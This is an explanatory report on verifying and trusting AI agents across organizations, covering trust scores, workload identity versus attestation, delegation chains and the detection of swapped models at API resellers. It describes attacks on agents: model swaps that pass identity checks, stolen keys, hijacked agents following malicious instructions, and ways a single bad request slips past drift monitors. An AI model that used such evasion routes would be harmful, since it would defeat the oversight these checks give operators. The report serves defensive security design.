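Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) sets 700 as the default minimum score for other agents to trust an agent. Its worked example rejects a new agent with a score of 500. The toolkit ignores any score an agent reports for itself and uses the one in its registry. It revokes an agent's credentials if the score is below 300. A separate monitor can quarantine an agent for 15 minutes, for example after 20 failures in a row.

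The weighted average has the weakness Hood warns about. An agent with a zero for security and perfect results for everything else would score 750, well above the default minimum. A company that uses the toolkit should set a separate minimum for security.

Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent. The *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives a four-input formula that differs from the specification's, and it treats idle agents differently. Suppose the purchasing agent has a score of 900 and the factory closes for ten days. Under the specification's defaults, the agent loses two points an hour and returns with 420, too low to do most of its work. Under the guide, it loses about six points in total. The formula is public, but a customer would have to read the code to find out which version it had.

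Nomotic, Hood's company, sells a product with simpler arithmetic. In Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, agents start at 0.5, gain 0.01 for each successful action and lose 0.05 for each rule violation. An agent scoring below 0.3 needs human approval for every action. Nomotic says the larger penalty makes trust harder to build than to lose, but the penalty is still fairly mild. By these two numbers alone, the score of an agent that broke a rule in one of every seven actions would still rise, though the product also penalizes unusual behavior.

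| Design | Does it publish its formula? | What does a low score trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| AGTP-TRUST | No, each issuer chooses one | Whatever the receiving company decides |
| ERC-8004 | It has no standard formula, but Quicknode publishes its own | Whatever the reader decides |
| AgentTrust | It publishes the penalties, but an AI model sets the basic rating | Nothing automatic |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Yes, in versions that conflict | Less access, then revoked credentials below 300 |
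| Nomotic | Yes, for the main gains and losses | Human approval of every action below 0.3 |

### Whether a score carries over to another task

An agent that is good at checking stock may be bad at negotiating prices, and a single score hides the difference. Microsoft's guide suggests a minimum score for each action, such as 500 for changing data and 700 for installing software. But each agent has only one score, so it could qualify to install software by doing well at other tasks. The guide counts tasks on live systems three times as heavily as others, which reflects their importance but not the skills they require.

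*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record, or card, for each type of work. In its example, two agents compete to audit the security of a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts judged 85% of the audits successful. A single score would probably favor the first agent. With separate cards, the debugging doesn't count, and the second agent wins because it has done more security work and has stronger evidence of its quality.

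This seems like the right answer, although Chishti and colleagues haven't tested their design. The main drawback is that each score is based on fewer outcomes. An agent with 98 good outcomes and no bad ones scores 0.99 under the beta rule, but if those outcomes are spread evenly over 14 types of task, it scores only 0.89 for each. A company could reduce the problem by grouping similar tasks, such as changing a delivery date and changing a delivery address.

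### Whether a score survives a new model or prompt

If the supplier moves its agent to a cheaper model, the agent's record still describes the old model. In ERC-8004, an owner can change the file that describes an agent without changing the agent's number, and the feedback stays with that number. The owner can also sell the agent's entry with its reputation. In the public discussion of ERC-8004, a developer who had explored tradable agents objected that a rated agent might not perform the same way for its buyer.

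Proponents reply that a good score follows an agent's behavior, so a change for the worse will soon lower it. Old evidence loses weight, and some products look for sudden changes. Microsoft's toolkit compares an agent's actions over the last hour with those of the past 30 days, using KL divergence, a measure that is zero when the two patterns match. The toolkit raises an alert when the measure exceeds 0.5. For example, if nine in ten of an agent's requests used to be about checking delivery dates and one in ten about changing them, an even split in the last hour would give 0.51. Nomotic lowers an agent's score when its behavior drifts, even if the agent hasn't broken a rule.

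These methods can't detect anything until the new version has made some requests, so its first requests benefit from the old version's record. They are also better at detecting a broad change than a single bad request. If the supplier's agent made its first request to change bank details among 99 ordinary requests in the same hour, Microsoft's measure would be only about 0.17.

The manufacturer could act sooner by combining scores with attestation. When the hash of the supplier's prompt changes, or its agent reports a new model, the manufacturer could keep only a tenth of the old evidence, which would lower a score of 0.97 to 0.90. It could then rerun tests like Red Hat's before restoring full access. Starting again from 0.50 would be safer but would penalize suppliers for routine improvements. Any reduction in the score also gives the supplier a reason to hide changes, so the manufacturer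 would need attestation that the supplier can't easily fake.

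## Is workload identity enough between organizations?

Workload identity lets the ordering system establish which program sent a request. Attestation also covers the model, tools and prompt the program uses. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about whether a company needs that extra evidence, especially for another company's agents. The table compares SPIRE in its usual settings with the released version of ATI.

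| | Workload identity (SPIRE) | Agent attestation (ATI) |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The machine and the program, before issuing a certificate | The model, tool list and system prompt, on every request |
| Who vouches | The SPIRE server of the agent's own company | The company's AgentCA for the approved setup, and the agent's host for the current one |
| What the verifier needs first | The trust domain's public keys | The AgentCA's public key |
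| How long it lasts | One hour by default | The token lasts until its expiry date, and each report covers one request |
| What can change unnoticed | The model, prompt and tools, unless a selector covers them | The rest of the agent's code, and anything a dishonest host hides |
| How to withdraw it | Delete the registration and wait for the certificate to expire | Add the agent to the revocation list of each company that receives its requests |
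| What it takes to run | A server, a helper on every machine and a registration for each agent | A certificate authority, a proxy in front of each agent and an approval for each change of setup |

The checks add almost no delay. Nguyen and Husain measured about 174 microseconds per request for all of ATI's checks, most of it spent verifying signatures. The simulation they timed had no signed reports, but another signature check would still take very little time compared with a model call that takes seconds. The main expense of both schemes is the staff time needed to run the servers and keep the registrations or approvals up to date.

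### A new model in the same container

Suppose the manufacturer runs its purchasing agent in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. One line in a settings file outside the container determines which model the agent uses. An employee edits that line to switch the agent to a cheaper model.

The program, its system account and the container image (the stored package from which the container starts) are the same as before, so SPIRE's selectors still match. The agent keeps its certificate, the helper keeps renewing it, and the ordering system cannot detect the change.

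With ATI, the agent's next report would include the new model's name, which wouldn't match the approved one, so the proxy would refuse the request. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, a swapped model passed every identity check, and only attestation stopped it.

Neither scheme would detect a change if the AI company put a different model behind the same name, because the settings file and the report would both still contain that name.

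### Whether pinning closes the gap

A supporter of workload identity could reply that the administrator chose weak selectors. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists selectors for a container's image and labels, so the administrator can pin the agent to one approved image. The pin should use the image's digest, a hash of its contents, rather than a tag such as "version 4". SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation for a commercial product, warns that a tag can later refer to a different image if someone uploads a new one under it.

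Pinning works well if the model's name and the prompt are inside the image. Changing either then changes the image's digest, and SPIRE won't issue a certificate until an administrator approves the new image. But companies often keep settings outside the image so they can change them without rebuilding it, and the digest doesn't cover those settings.

Other selectors have similar gaps. An administrator could require a label containing the hash of the approved prompt, but the label shows only what someone wrote when the container started. SPIRE can also check the hash of the program file, but for an agent written in Python, that file is normally the Python interpreter, which is the same for every Python program on the machine. According to SPIRE's documentation, a malicious program could also tie up the helper by making it hash a very large file.

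Kasselman and colleagues allow stronger checks in AIMS, including checks of the agent's configuration, so the manufacturer could add one that compares the model setting and the prompt with the approved versions at every certificate renewal. After a swap, the helper would not get a new certificate, and the old one would expire within the hour.

ATI would catch the same swap at the next request. The difference hardly matters for an agent that orders bearings twice a day, but an agent that pays someone every minute could make nearly 60 payments before its certificate expired.

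Pinning the configuration can close most of the gap inside one company, where the manufacturer chooses the checks and can inspect the results. As with ATI, someone has to approve each new prompt. The company also has to build the check itself.

### An agent from another trust domain

Now suppose the supplier's agent connects to the ordering system with a certificate for `spiffe://supplier.example/delivery-agent`. The supplier's SPIRE server signed the certificate, but the ordering system has only the manufacturer's keys, so it can't verify the signature. ATI would fail the same way if the manufacturer didn't have the public key of the supplier's AgentCA.

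Trust domains solve this problem by federating, which means that one domain obtains the keys it needs to check the other's certificates. SPIFFE has a stable standard for this, and use between different companies is one of its stated purposes. It would work like this:

1. The supplier publishes its bundle, a file of the public keys that verify its certificates, at a fixed web address.
2. An administrator at the manufacturer enters three settings: the address, the method for authenticating it, and the name of the trust domain, `supplier.example`.
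3. The manufacturer's SPIRE server downloads the bundle, stores it under that name and passes it to the ordering system.
4. When the supplier's agent connects, the ordering system checks its certificate against the supplier's bundle and no other.
5. The server downloads the bundle again at the interval the supplier suggests. If the supplier suggests none, the standard recommends every five minutes.

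The relationship is one-way. If the supplier's systems also need to recognize the purchasing agent, the supplier has to repeat the steps with the manufacturer's bundle.

The second step needs the most care, because anyone who can change those settings can make the manufacturer accept false identities. The standard warns that attackers can alter or forge emails, so the supplier shouldn't just email the address. The fourth step matters too, because if the manufacturer put all its partners' keys in one list, a company that sells it screws could sign a certificate in the bearing supplier's name, and the ordering system would accept it.

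The repeated downloads let the supplier replace its keys without interrupting business. The supplier should publish a new key three to five intervals before using it, which is 15 to 25 minutes at the five-minute setting. To end the relationship, the manufacturer deletes the bundle and stops downloading it, which shuts out all the supplier's agents. It can block a single agent by removing that agent's name from the ordering system's permissions.

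At least one project already uses this method for agents. AGNTCY's *Federation Bundle Profiles* describes how the servers in its agent directory exchange bundles. The servers can authenticate each other with ordinary web certificates or with SPIFFE certificates. The SPIFFE option does not rely on public certificate authorities, but the administrator needs a trustworthy first copy of the bundle.

### What the manufacturer still can't see

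Federation protects against the stranger who wants to change the bank account, because the stranger can't get a certificate from the supplier's server. It gives the manufacturer little information about the supplier's real agent. The certificate contains a name and a key, but normally not the selectors behind them. It would look the same whether the supplier had pinned the image and checked the prompt at every renewal or had checked only the system account.

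Otsuka and colleagues complain that workload identity authenticates the container but not its content. This matters more between companies, because the manufacturer can tighten the checks on its own agents but not on the supplier's.

Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, makes a related objection. SPIRE's helper has to be on the same machine as the program it checks, so the manufacturer can't use its own helper to inspect a program in the supplier's data center. Segat concludes that SPIRE federation trusts an entire domain. That is slightly too broad, since the manufacturer can choose to accept only the delivery agent's name from that domain. But the supplier alone decides which program receives that name.

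If the supplier's staff changed the model, SPIRE federation wouldn't reveal the change to the manufacturer unless the supplier's own checks caught it. ATI would reveal it if the supplier's host reported accurately and the supplier's AgentCA hadn't approved the change. Attestation therefore helps the manufacturer detect the supplier's mistakes, but it can't establish that the supplier is honest.

### Other ways to share keys

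ATI's exchange of AgentCA keys closely resembles SPIFFE federation. Its rule that each AgentCA can certify identities only within its own organization has the same effect as keeping SPIFFE trust bundles separate.

SPIFFE's method is more complete because it includes the regular downloads that let a partner replace its keys. Nguyen and Husain leave out key replacement, and they haven't built a way to distribute revocations. If the supplier's agent goes wrong, the manufacturer can block it immediately, but each of the supplier's other customers has to find out and block it separately.

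With either method, someone has to set up every relationship by hand. If 100 companies all dealt with one another, they would need 9,900 one-way relationships under SPIFFE. Segat proposes keeping the shared information on a distributed ledger, a record that the members maintain together so none of them can secretly change it. The ledger would hold each domain's keys and record which companies have joined or left. It would also list the verifiers that members accept, so two companies that don't trust each other could still agree on who may judge attestation evidence. Agents wouldn't consult the ledger for each request, because its records rarely change.

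Segat has designed this but hasn't built it. The choice of ledger, the method for reaching agreement and the rules for who may change the record are all undecided. A manufacturer with 30 suppliers can manage 30 bundles without a ledger. The idea makes more sense for a large industry group whose members don't want any one company to control the list, although an ordinary web server run by a neutral body might also be enough. Segat plans to compare a ledger with a web server.

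None of this helps with Northfield, the bearing maker that the manufacturer has never dealt with. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a way to find an unknown domain's keys from its name. Northfield would publish a small file at `https://northfield.example/.well-known/wimse-trust-domain` that gives the location of its bundle. When Northfield's agent arrived, the ordering system would fetch the file, confirm that the name in it matched and then fetch the keys.

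This works much like Web Bot Auth's key lookup and has the same limits, including the delay before other companies stop accepting a stolen key. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho title one section of the draft "Discovery Is Not Trust" and warn that someone who took over an expired domain could publish new keys and impersonate all of its agents. If the manufacturer has entered a partner's keys by hand, those keys are used instead of the lookup. As of July 2026, the draft was a first version that no working group had adopted.

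### The critics' arguments

In the OpenID Foundation paper, South argues that SPIFFE "fundamentally relies on knowledge and control" of the infrastructure where a program runs. An agent that works across companies needs an identity that a third party can verify without seeing its host. South therefore expects SPIFFE to work well inside one company but fail between companies.

South's argument is right about issuing a certificate but overstates what is needed to check one. The supplier needs control of its own machines to issue the certificate, which it has. The manufacturer can check it with only the supplier's public keys, which federation provides. The argument does hold for the evidence behind the certificate, which the manufacturer can't inspect.

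South also describes a partial remedy that keeps SPIFFE. A company could add the model, provider and version to the agent's identity token, which South considers the most likely approach for companies in the near term. The manufacturer could then refuse agents that run a model it doesn't accept. But it would be relying on what the supplier stated when the token was issued, so if the model changed ten minutes later, the manufacturer wouldn't see the change until the next token.

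*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a rival to SPIFFE called the Agent Identity Protocol and lists three reasons why SPIFFE suits agents poorly. Prakash concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for long-running programs inside Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

Prakash's first objection is that SPIRE needs its own infrastructure. That could put off a small company like Northfield, but it matters less to a large manufacturer that already runs SPIRE for its other software. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. The receiving company can also avoid most of the work, because SPIFFE's federation standard lets a system download a partner's bundle and check certificates without running SPIRE itself. ATI needs infrastructure too, including a certificate authority and a proxy in front of each agent.

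The next objection is that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. For example, an agent may create another agent to compare three freight quotes and shut it down 20 seconds later. Prakash makes this objection but gives no measurement. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that the helper program on each machine requests certificates in advance and stores them until a program needs one. A new agent whose name is already registered could therefore get a certificate without waiting for the server.

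That reply is harder to apply to short-lived agents, because the stored certificates belong to registered names. If the manufacturer creates 500 such agents under one registration, they all share a name. To give each its own name, the manufacturer would have to create 500 registrations and then delete them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation, but a one-hour certificate lasts 180 times as long as a 20-second agent. The manufacturer could shorten the certificate's lifetime, but everything else would then have to renew its certificates more often.

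AIP lets short-lived agents skip registration. Each one generates a key pair and uses the public key as its identifier, and the agent that created it signs a statement giving it limited authority. Nobody has to contact a server. This seems better suited to agents that exist for seconds, and SPIFFE's supporters don't yet have an equally simple answer.

Prakash's last objection is that a SPIFFE identity doesn't carry over between the protocols agents use. Prakash points out that nothing maps the SPIFFE certificate an agent uses with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, to its agent card in Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents work with each other. Someone has to write the rules that connect a SPIFFE ID to a card, and until then two companies may do it in incompatible ways. The credentials themselves aren't the obstacle, since Kasselman and colleagues note that WIMSE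 proof tokens can work with many protocols, and Segat reports that A2A cards can already list mutual TLS as a way to authenticate.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) adds that SPIFFE ties an identity to a program and OAuth ties it to a token, but neither ties it to each tool call. WIMSE's request signatures solve much of this problem, because the agent signs every request with its own key. But they don't set rules for what a call may contain, such as a maximum order value, or provide a signed receipt for the result. The ordering system would have to do both.

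Version 03 of the AIMS draft has text in both its security and authorization sections, so one common criticism is out of date. Otsuka and colleagues objected that the security section read "TODO Security", and Prakash attributed the same words to the authorization section. The security section is still short and mostly refers readers to the security advice in other standards.

### Limits on a foreign agent's access

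For requests between companies, Kasselman and colleagues also suggest letting the receiving company issue the permission. The supplier's agent first asks its own authorization server for a signed grant. It then takes the grant to the manufacturer's authorization server, which checks it and issues a new access token. The manufacturer decides what goes in that token, so it can let the agent change only the delivery dates for the supplier's own orders.

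Cloud companies use a similar exchange, called Workload Identity Federation, to admit programs that run elsewhere. Segat finds that it allows more detailed rules than SPIFFE federation, because the receiving company can set conditions on each statement in the incoming token. But the company can check only those statements, not the program that sent them. Segat wants to add token exchange and remote attestation to SPIRE. AIMS already combines SPIFFE with OAuth's exchange, so remote attestation is the larger missing piece.

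### Using both

The two schemes are more compatible than the debate suggests. ATI's identity tokens already use a WIMSE format, and Kasselman and colleagues allow a workload credential to carry attestation evidence.

Segat describes an experimental plugin that makes SPIRE issue identities on a machine only after Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, has checked that machine. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page lists two early drafts from 2026 that would go further. One puts remote attestation evidence in a workload identity token, and the other links a program's identity to evidence about the hardware it runs on. The working group had adopted neither when Segat wrote in September.

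The manufacturer could use workload identity for every request and ask for attestation only for higher-stakes ones. The supplier's agent would need only its certificate to look up a delivery date, but would also have to report its model and prompt before changing a large order. This would keep most requests simple and limit how often a routine change to the supplier's prompt blocks its business.

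People disagree about who should check a supplier's agent. Under workload identity, the supplier checks it and the manufacturer relies on the result, perhaps with a contract that sets minimum standards. Supporters of attestation want the manufacturer to check some of the evidence itself. For delivery dates, a contract and a well-run SPIRE server are probably enough. For large orders, the extra evidence seems worth having, since an honest supplier can easily miss a change one of its employees made.

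The arguments about speed and detection are easier to settle because both can be measured. Nguyen and Husain ran their attacks in a single process, and Segat's planned measurements cover key changes and departing members but not swapped models. A better test would use two separately run companies and three setups: SPIRE federation with ordinary selectors, the same with a configuration check at every renewal, and the same with ATI's signed reports on every request. Testers would swap a model, edit a prompt and replace a tool, then count the requests the other company accepted before it detected the change. They would also start several hundred agents that each run for 20 seconds and time how long each waited for its own credential.

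If the renewal checks caught nearly every change within the hour, few companies would need per-request attestation except for payments. If the short-lived agents spent much of their 20 seconds waiting, Prakash would be right that they need a different kind of identity.

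## Can an agent's origin and owner be established?

Suppose an AI agent books the wrong truck and costs a manufacturer $8,000. The manufacturer's lawyers would want to know which program made the booking, which company is responsible for that program, who gave it permission, and whether it was running the model its operator advertised. They would need the agent's provenance, which is the record of who built, configured and deployed it, and from which model and components, but no single system keeps the whole record yet.

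### Telling copies apart

The supplier might run its delivery agent on 50 machines at once, all with the same weights, instructions and tools. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, asks whether 17 running instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent. Nobody can read those from a model's weights, so an investigator would have to infer them from behavior. The count may also depend on whether the operator copied only the weights, the instructions too, or the whole conversation so far.

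Security engineers can avoid this question by identifying a key instead. Each copy of the agent generates a key pair when it starts, and the supplier certifies the public key. "This instance" then means whichever process can sign with the private key. But if the private key is stored in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the disk also copies the identity. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies could present the same credential at once.

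Binding an agent's key to hardware makes the agent harder to clone. A security chip can create a private key that never leaves it, so copying the disk to another machine does not copy the key. A thief would have to break the chip or send requests through the original machine. Hardware does much less against an operator who wants many copies, because the operator can buy 50 machines and certify 50 keys. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that tying a credential to protected hardware makes cloning harder but does not prevent it.

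The manufacturer often doesn't need to count the copies of its purchasing agent, because the ordering system can keep one running total of what they all spend. If each copy enforced its own limit of $10,000 a day instead, 50 copies could spend $500,000 a day. A separate key for each copy is more useful after an incident, when an investigator needs to find the one copy that read a malicious PDF.

### Tying an agent to a legal owner

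Banks have to check who their customers are, and some companies now sell similar "know your agent" checks for software. The result can be a verifiable credential, a signed statement in a standard format that its holder can show to anyone. For Northfield, it could work like this:

1. A verification company looks up Northfield in the official company register and confirms that one of its officers made the request.
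2. It signs a credential containing Northfield's legal name, registration number and public key.
3. Northfield signs a second credential, which contains its agent's public key and what the agent may do.
4. The agent shows both credentials to the manufacturer and signs a one-time number to prove that it holds its private key.
5. The manufacturer checks the signatures and the expiry dates, and whether anyone has withdrawn either credential.

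The manufacturer has to trust the verification company but needs no earlier contact with Northfield. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) add that the holder can limit what it reveals to the facts a check requires. They expect many companies to combine these credentials with ordinary login systems, which already have well-tested ways to renew and revoke access. Otsuka and colleagues found that the products on sale use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities, so Northfield might need several credentials to satisfy all its customers.

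If a thief steals the agent's private key, the thief's requests will carry Northfield's legal name and pass every check. Prakash acknowledges that the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) has no defense against this. Northfield can withdraw the credential once it notices the theft, but until then the manufacturer's records will attribute the thief's orders to Northfield. The two companies could agree in advance who pays for orders signed before Northfield reports a theft.

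Using two credentials limits the damage from a theft. Northfield can keep its main key offline, so a thief who breaks into the agent's machine gets only the agent's key, and Northfield can replace that key without having the company checked again. South also suggests credentials that work for a fixed number of operations. If a stolen credential allows 20 requests, the thief can make at most 20, even if news of the theft spreads slowly.

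A shell company is harder to deal with because its credential may be accurate. A fraudster could register a company, pass the check the next day and never put any money in its bank account. The manufacturer would know whom to sue, but the company would have no money to recover.

Some legal scholars want a new kind of company to establish who owns an AI agent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes the "A-corp," which humans would own and AIs would run. It is modeled on the ordinary corporation, which gave people harmed by a large enterprise a registered entity to sue and identifiable assets to claim. In May, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

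Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An agent may have no such officeholder. If Rajagopalan is right, an owner's credential should name a responsible person as well as a company. The manufacturer could also ask an unfamiliar company for a deposit or proof of insurance before accepting a large order.

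Anonymous operators are already common among services that resell access to well-known AI models without documenting where they get it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 of these services. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

### Following authority down a chain

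Dana, the buyer, tells the purchasing agent to get 400 bearings delivered by Friday. The purchasing agent asks a freight agent to arrange transport, and the freight agent starts a sub-agent to compare quotes. When the sub-agent contacts a trucking company, the trucking company should be able to confirm that the sub-agent's authority began with Dana and that no agent passed on more authority than it had.

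South and colleagues use three tokens to record the first step. The login provider signs an ID token that identifies Dana, and an agent-ID token describes the purchasing agent. Dana then signs a delegation token containing the agent's limits, an expiry time and a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as its hash. The hashes stop anyone from attaching Dana's permission to a different agent.

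Somebody also has to set the limits, which the AIMS draft leaves open. South and colleagues suggest that Dana write them in plain language, such as "book freight for this order, but stay out of the finance folders." A language model would turn this into exact access rules for Dana to correct and approve, and ordinary software would enforce them, so a hijacked agent couldn't persuade the enforcer to ignore them. But the team leaves testing the translation to future work, and Dana might approve a bad translation without reading it.

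AIP extends the record to later steps. Its token is a chain of signed blocks, and each agent that passes on work adds a block without being able to change the earlier ones. Dana's order might produce this chain:

| Block | Who signs it | Who receives authority | Permitted actions | Spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's system, for Dana | Purchasing agent | Get quotes, book freight, send email | $500 |
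| 1 | Purchasing agent | Freight agent | Get quotes, book freight | $400 |
| 2 | Freight agent | Quote sub-agent | Get quotes | $1 |
| 3 | Quote sub-agent | Nobody | None (it reports the result and a cost of $0.03) | None |

Block 0 also sets an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, and each delegation must include a reason. If the freight agent tried to give the sub-agent access to email, the trucking company would reject the token, because its software checks the request against the limits in every block. The software can do this without contacting an authorization server.

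Prakash tested AIP with six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped only 67%. The comparison somewhat favors AIP, because the attacks that ordinary tokens missed were delegating too many times and leaving out the reason, and those tokens have no rule against either. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules, but none of them involved a stolen key or an agent that misused its legitimate authority.

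In ten runs with a real AI model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%, to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so the timings don't include the delays of a real network. Each delegation adds less than 400 bytes to the token.

AIP's spending limits don't cap an agent's total spending, because the systems that check the token don't keep a running total. With the $400 limit in Block 1, the freight agent could spend $400 with each of three trucking companies. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that, before each transaction, a system check the organization's current record of who may approve what, the same record that governs its employees. The system would reserve the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, then issue a single-use credential. It would also detect if Dana had lost her purchasing authority last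 week, which her signature alone wouldn't reveal. However, this requires checking a central record for every transaction, which AIP was designed to avoid.

### Where the chain breaks

If Dana cancels the order, the freight agent and its sub-agent may still hold valid tokens. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved." With OAuth token exchange, each agent must request its token from a server, which can refuse the next request, but this slows every step. AIP's agents can extend a chain without reporting it, so there may be no list of the tokens to cancel. Prakash relies mainly on tokens that expire in less than an hour.

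*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent research, describes a design called VERA that revokes one link between two agents at a time. An agent further down the chain keeps its access as long as it still has permission through another, independent chain. The freight agent could therefore lose access to Dana's order and keep working on a colleague's. Someone has to keep an up-to-date record of who has delegated what to whom, which is difficult when the agents belong to several companies.

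Companies may define the same permission differently. "Book freight" might include buying insurance at the trucking company but not at the manufacturer, and without a shared vocabulary, software can't tell whether a permission has narrowed. Each company also keeps its own log in its own format. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no protocol in use can prove which person authorized a particular action at the third or fourth step.

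The result in Block 3 is the sub-agent's own report, and its signature shows who made the report but not whether it is true. The freight agent or an outside party can check the result and add a signature, but AIP doesn't require this.

The protection also disappears if the system at the end of the chain doesn't check the token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools, in which none had authentication.

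### Signed agent cards and model files

In the A2A protocol, an agent publishes a card at a fixed web address with its name, its skills and how to authenticate to it. If the operator signs the card, the manufacturer can detect any later change and see which key the operator used. But operators write these cards themselves, as they do in Web Bot Auth, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the claims about the model or the agent's behavior.

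Signed model files give stronger evidence about one component of an agent, its model. A developer signs a hash of the file that holds the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the file can detect a substitute. Sigstore and SLSA, which software companies already use to track where their code comes from, now cover AI models too. Their records can include how a developer trained and later adjusted a model, and SLSA grades how much of that history an outsider can verify.

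If the supplier downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, it can make this check itself. If it rents the model from another company, it never receives the file, and a signature on the file can't show which model the remote server loaded.

### Checking a rented model from outside

A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper one. Researchers have therefore tried to identify a model from its answers alone. LLMmap, for example, sends a few carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Model Equality Testing (MET) collects many answers and tests whether they could have come from the same distribution as the real model's.

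Zhang and colleagues used both on three of the resellers they had identified. They tested 24 endpoints with LLMmap, each endpoint being one model offered by one service, and 11 didn't match the model the service claimed to sell. At two of the services, the model sold as "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

But a match didn't guarantee accurate answers. All three resellers passed the LLMmap test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model accessed through them answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's official service. The researchers couldn't tell why.

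These methods work less well on subtle substitutions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish models from compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely and cost less to run. The programs were right about half the time, no better than chance. MET also did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognize test questions and send only those to the real model.

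TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to catch a provider that swaps in a different model for only some requests. It scores how surprising each answer would be if it had come from the claimed model. An honest provider's settings, such as how much randomness it allows, tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that still look very unusual. The scoring requires the model's weights, so the method works only for models that anyone can download.

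With 10% of requests sent to a substitute model and 200 test questions, API-TAIL detected the swap 99% of the time in the median case. It caught some substitutes every time, but in one setting it never caught the previous version of the same model. When the share of swapped requests rose to 25%, it still caught that version only 7% of the time. This is a serious gap, because an older version of the same model is an obvious substitute for a provider to use.

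The other danger is falsely accusing an honest provider. A provider may change its system prompt or switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which will change the answers even though the model is the same. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) tested six earlier methods on coding agents, and all six wrongly flagged honest providers after at least one legitimate change. Three of them, including MET, did so every time the provider switched reasoning off.

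CertClaim starts with a list of the settings an honest provider may use. The tester runs the real model under each of them, gives the suspect service similar coding tasks, and compares several kinds of evidence, such as the order in which the agent edits and tests its code. The tester rejects the provider's claim only if no single setting on the list explains all the evidence. If the list omits a setting that an honest provider uses, the tester could wrongly reject that provider's claim.

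The table shows the error rates, which come from different tests and so aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Test | Honest services it accused | Substitutions it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Zhang and colleagues, three complete swaps | 3% | 5% |
| MET | The same | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| API-TAIL | 10% of requests swapped, 200 questions | At most 6.9% for any of 26 honest endpoints | 1% in the median case, 100% in the worst |
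| CertClaim | Complete swaps, average of 18 settings | 1%, fixed for the comparison | 3% |

Most of the models CertClaim missed were blends of the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model. The rates for the older methods depend heavily on the test. Lu and colleagues found that LLMmap and MET each wrongly flagged 14.6% of honest services, several times the rates in the table, even when the providers used their default settings.

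Even a 3% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when few services cheat. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services cheat and a customer tests them all with LLMmap. At the rates in the table, the customer would flag about 48 of the cheating services and about 28 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged services would be honest. A failed test is therefore better grounds for asking questions or testing again than for cancelling a contract.

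The manufacturer would have trouble running any of these tests on the supplier's agent, which answers little besides questions about delivery dates. The supplier could run them more easily because it can send any questions it likes to the model, which it rents from another company.

Protected hardware has weaknesses, but Cai and colleagues consider it the most robust answer if the company renting out the model will offer it. When they ran a small model on a graphics chip with this protection, it lost less than 3% of its speed while handling 64 simultaneous requests.

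## Does a verified agent behave as expected?

When a supplier's agent asks a manufacturer to move a delivery date, the manufacturer may already know which company owns the agent, which model it runs and what its system prompt contains. Security researchers disagree about how much protection this provides. Supporters of identity and attestation expect these checks to stop most attackers before an agent does anything. Critics say that a genuine, unaltered agent can still follow a malicious instruction or go beyond its task, so they want a separate check on every action.

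Nguyen and Husain tested both kinds of check in the ATI experiment, switching them on one layer at a time and counting how many attacks failed.

### The ATI experiment

Each of the eight simulated organizations had five agents, which handled admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and contact with other organizations. Every agent had its own database and had to ask another agent for any other data. Most of the attacks took place within one organization, and the rest involved two.

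Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks and six ordinary tasks. They worded each attack five ways and ran each wording three times on each of five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), for 75 trials per attack. Five AI models then read the record of each trial and decided by majority vote whether the attack had failed.

The first round had no checks. Later rounds added four layers in turn:

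- Identity requires a signature from the sender's key.
- Trust requires a valid certificate from an authority that the organizations accept.
- Attestation compares the agent's model, one of its tools and its system prompt with the approved versions.
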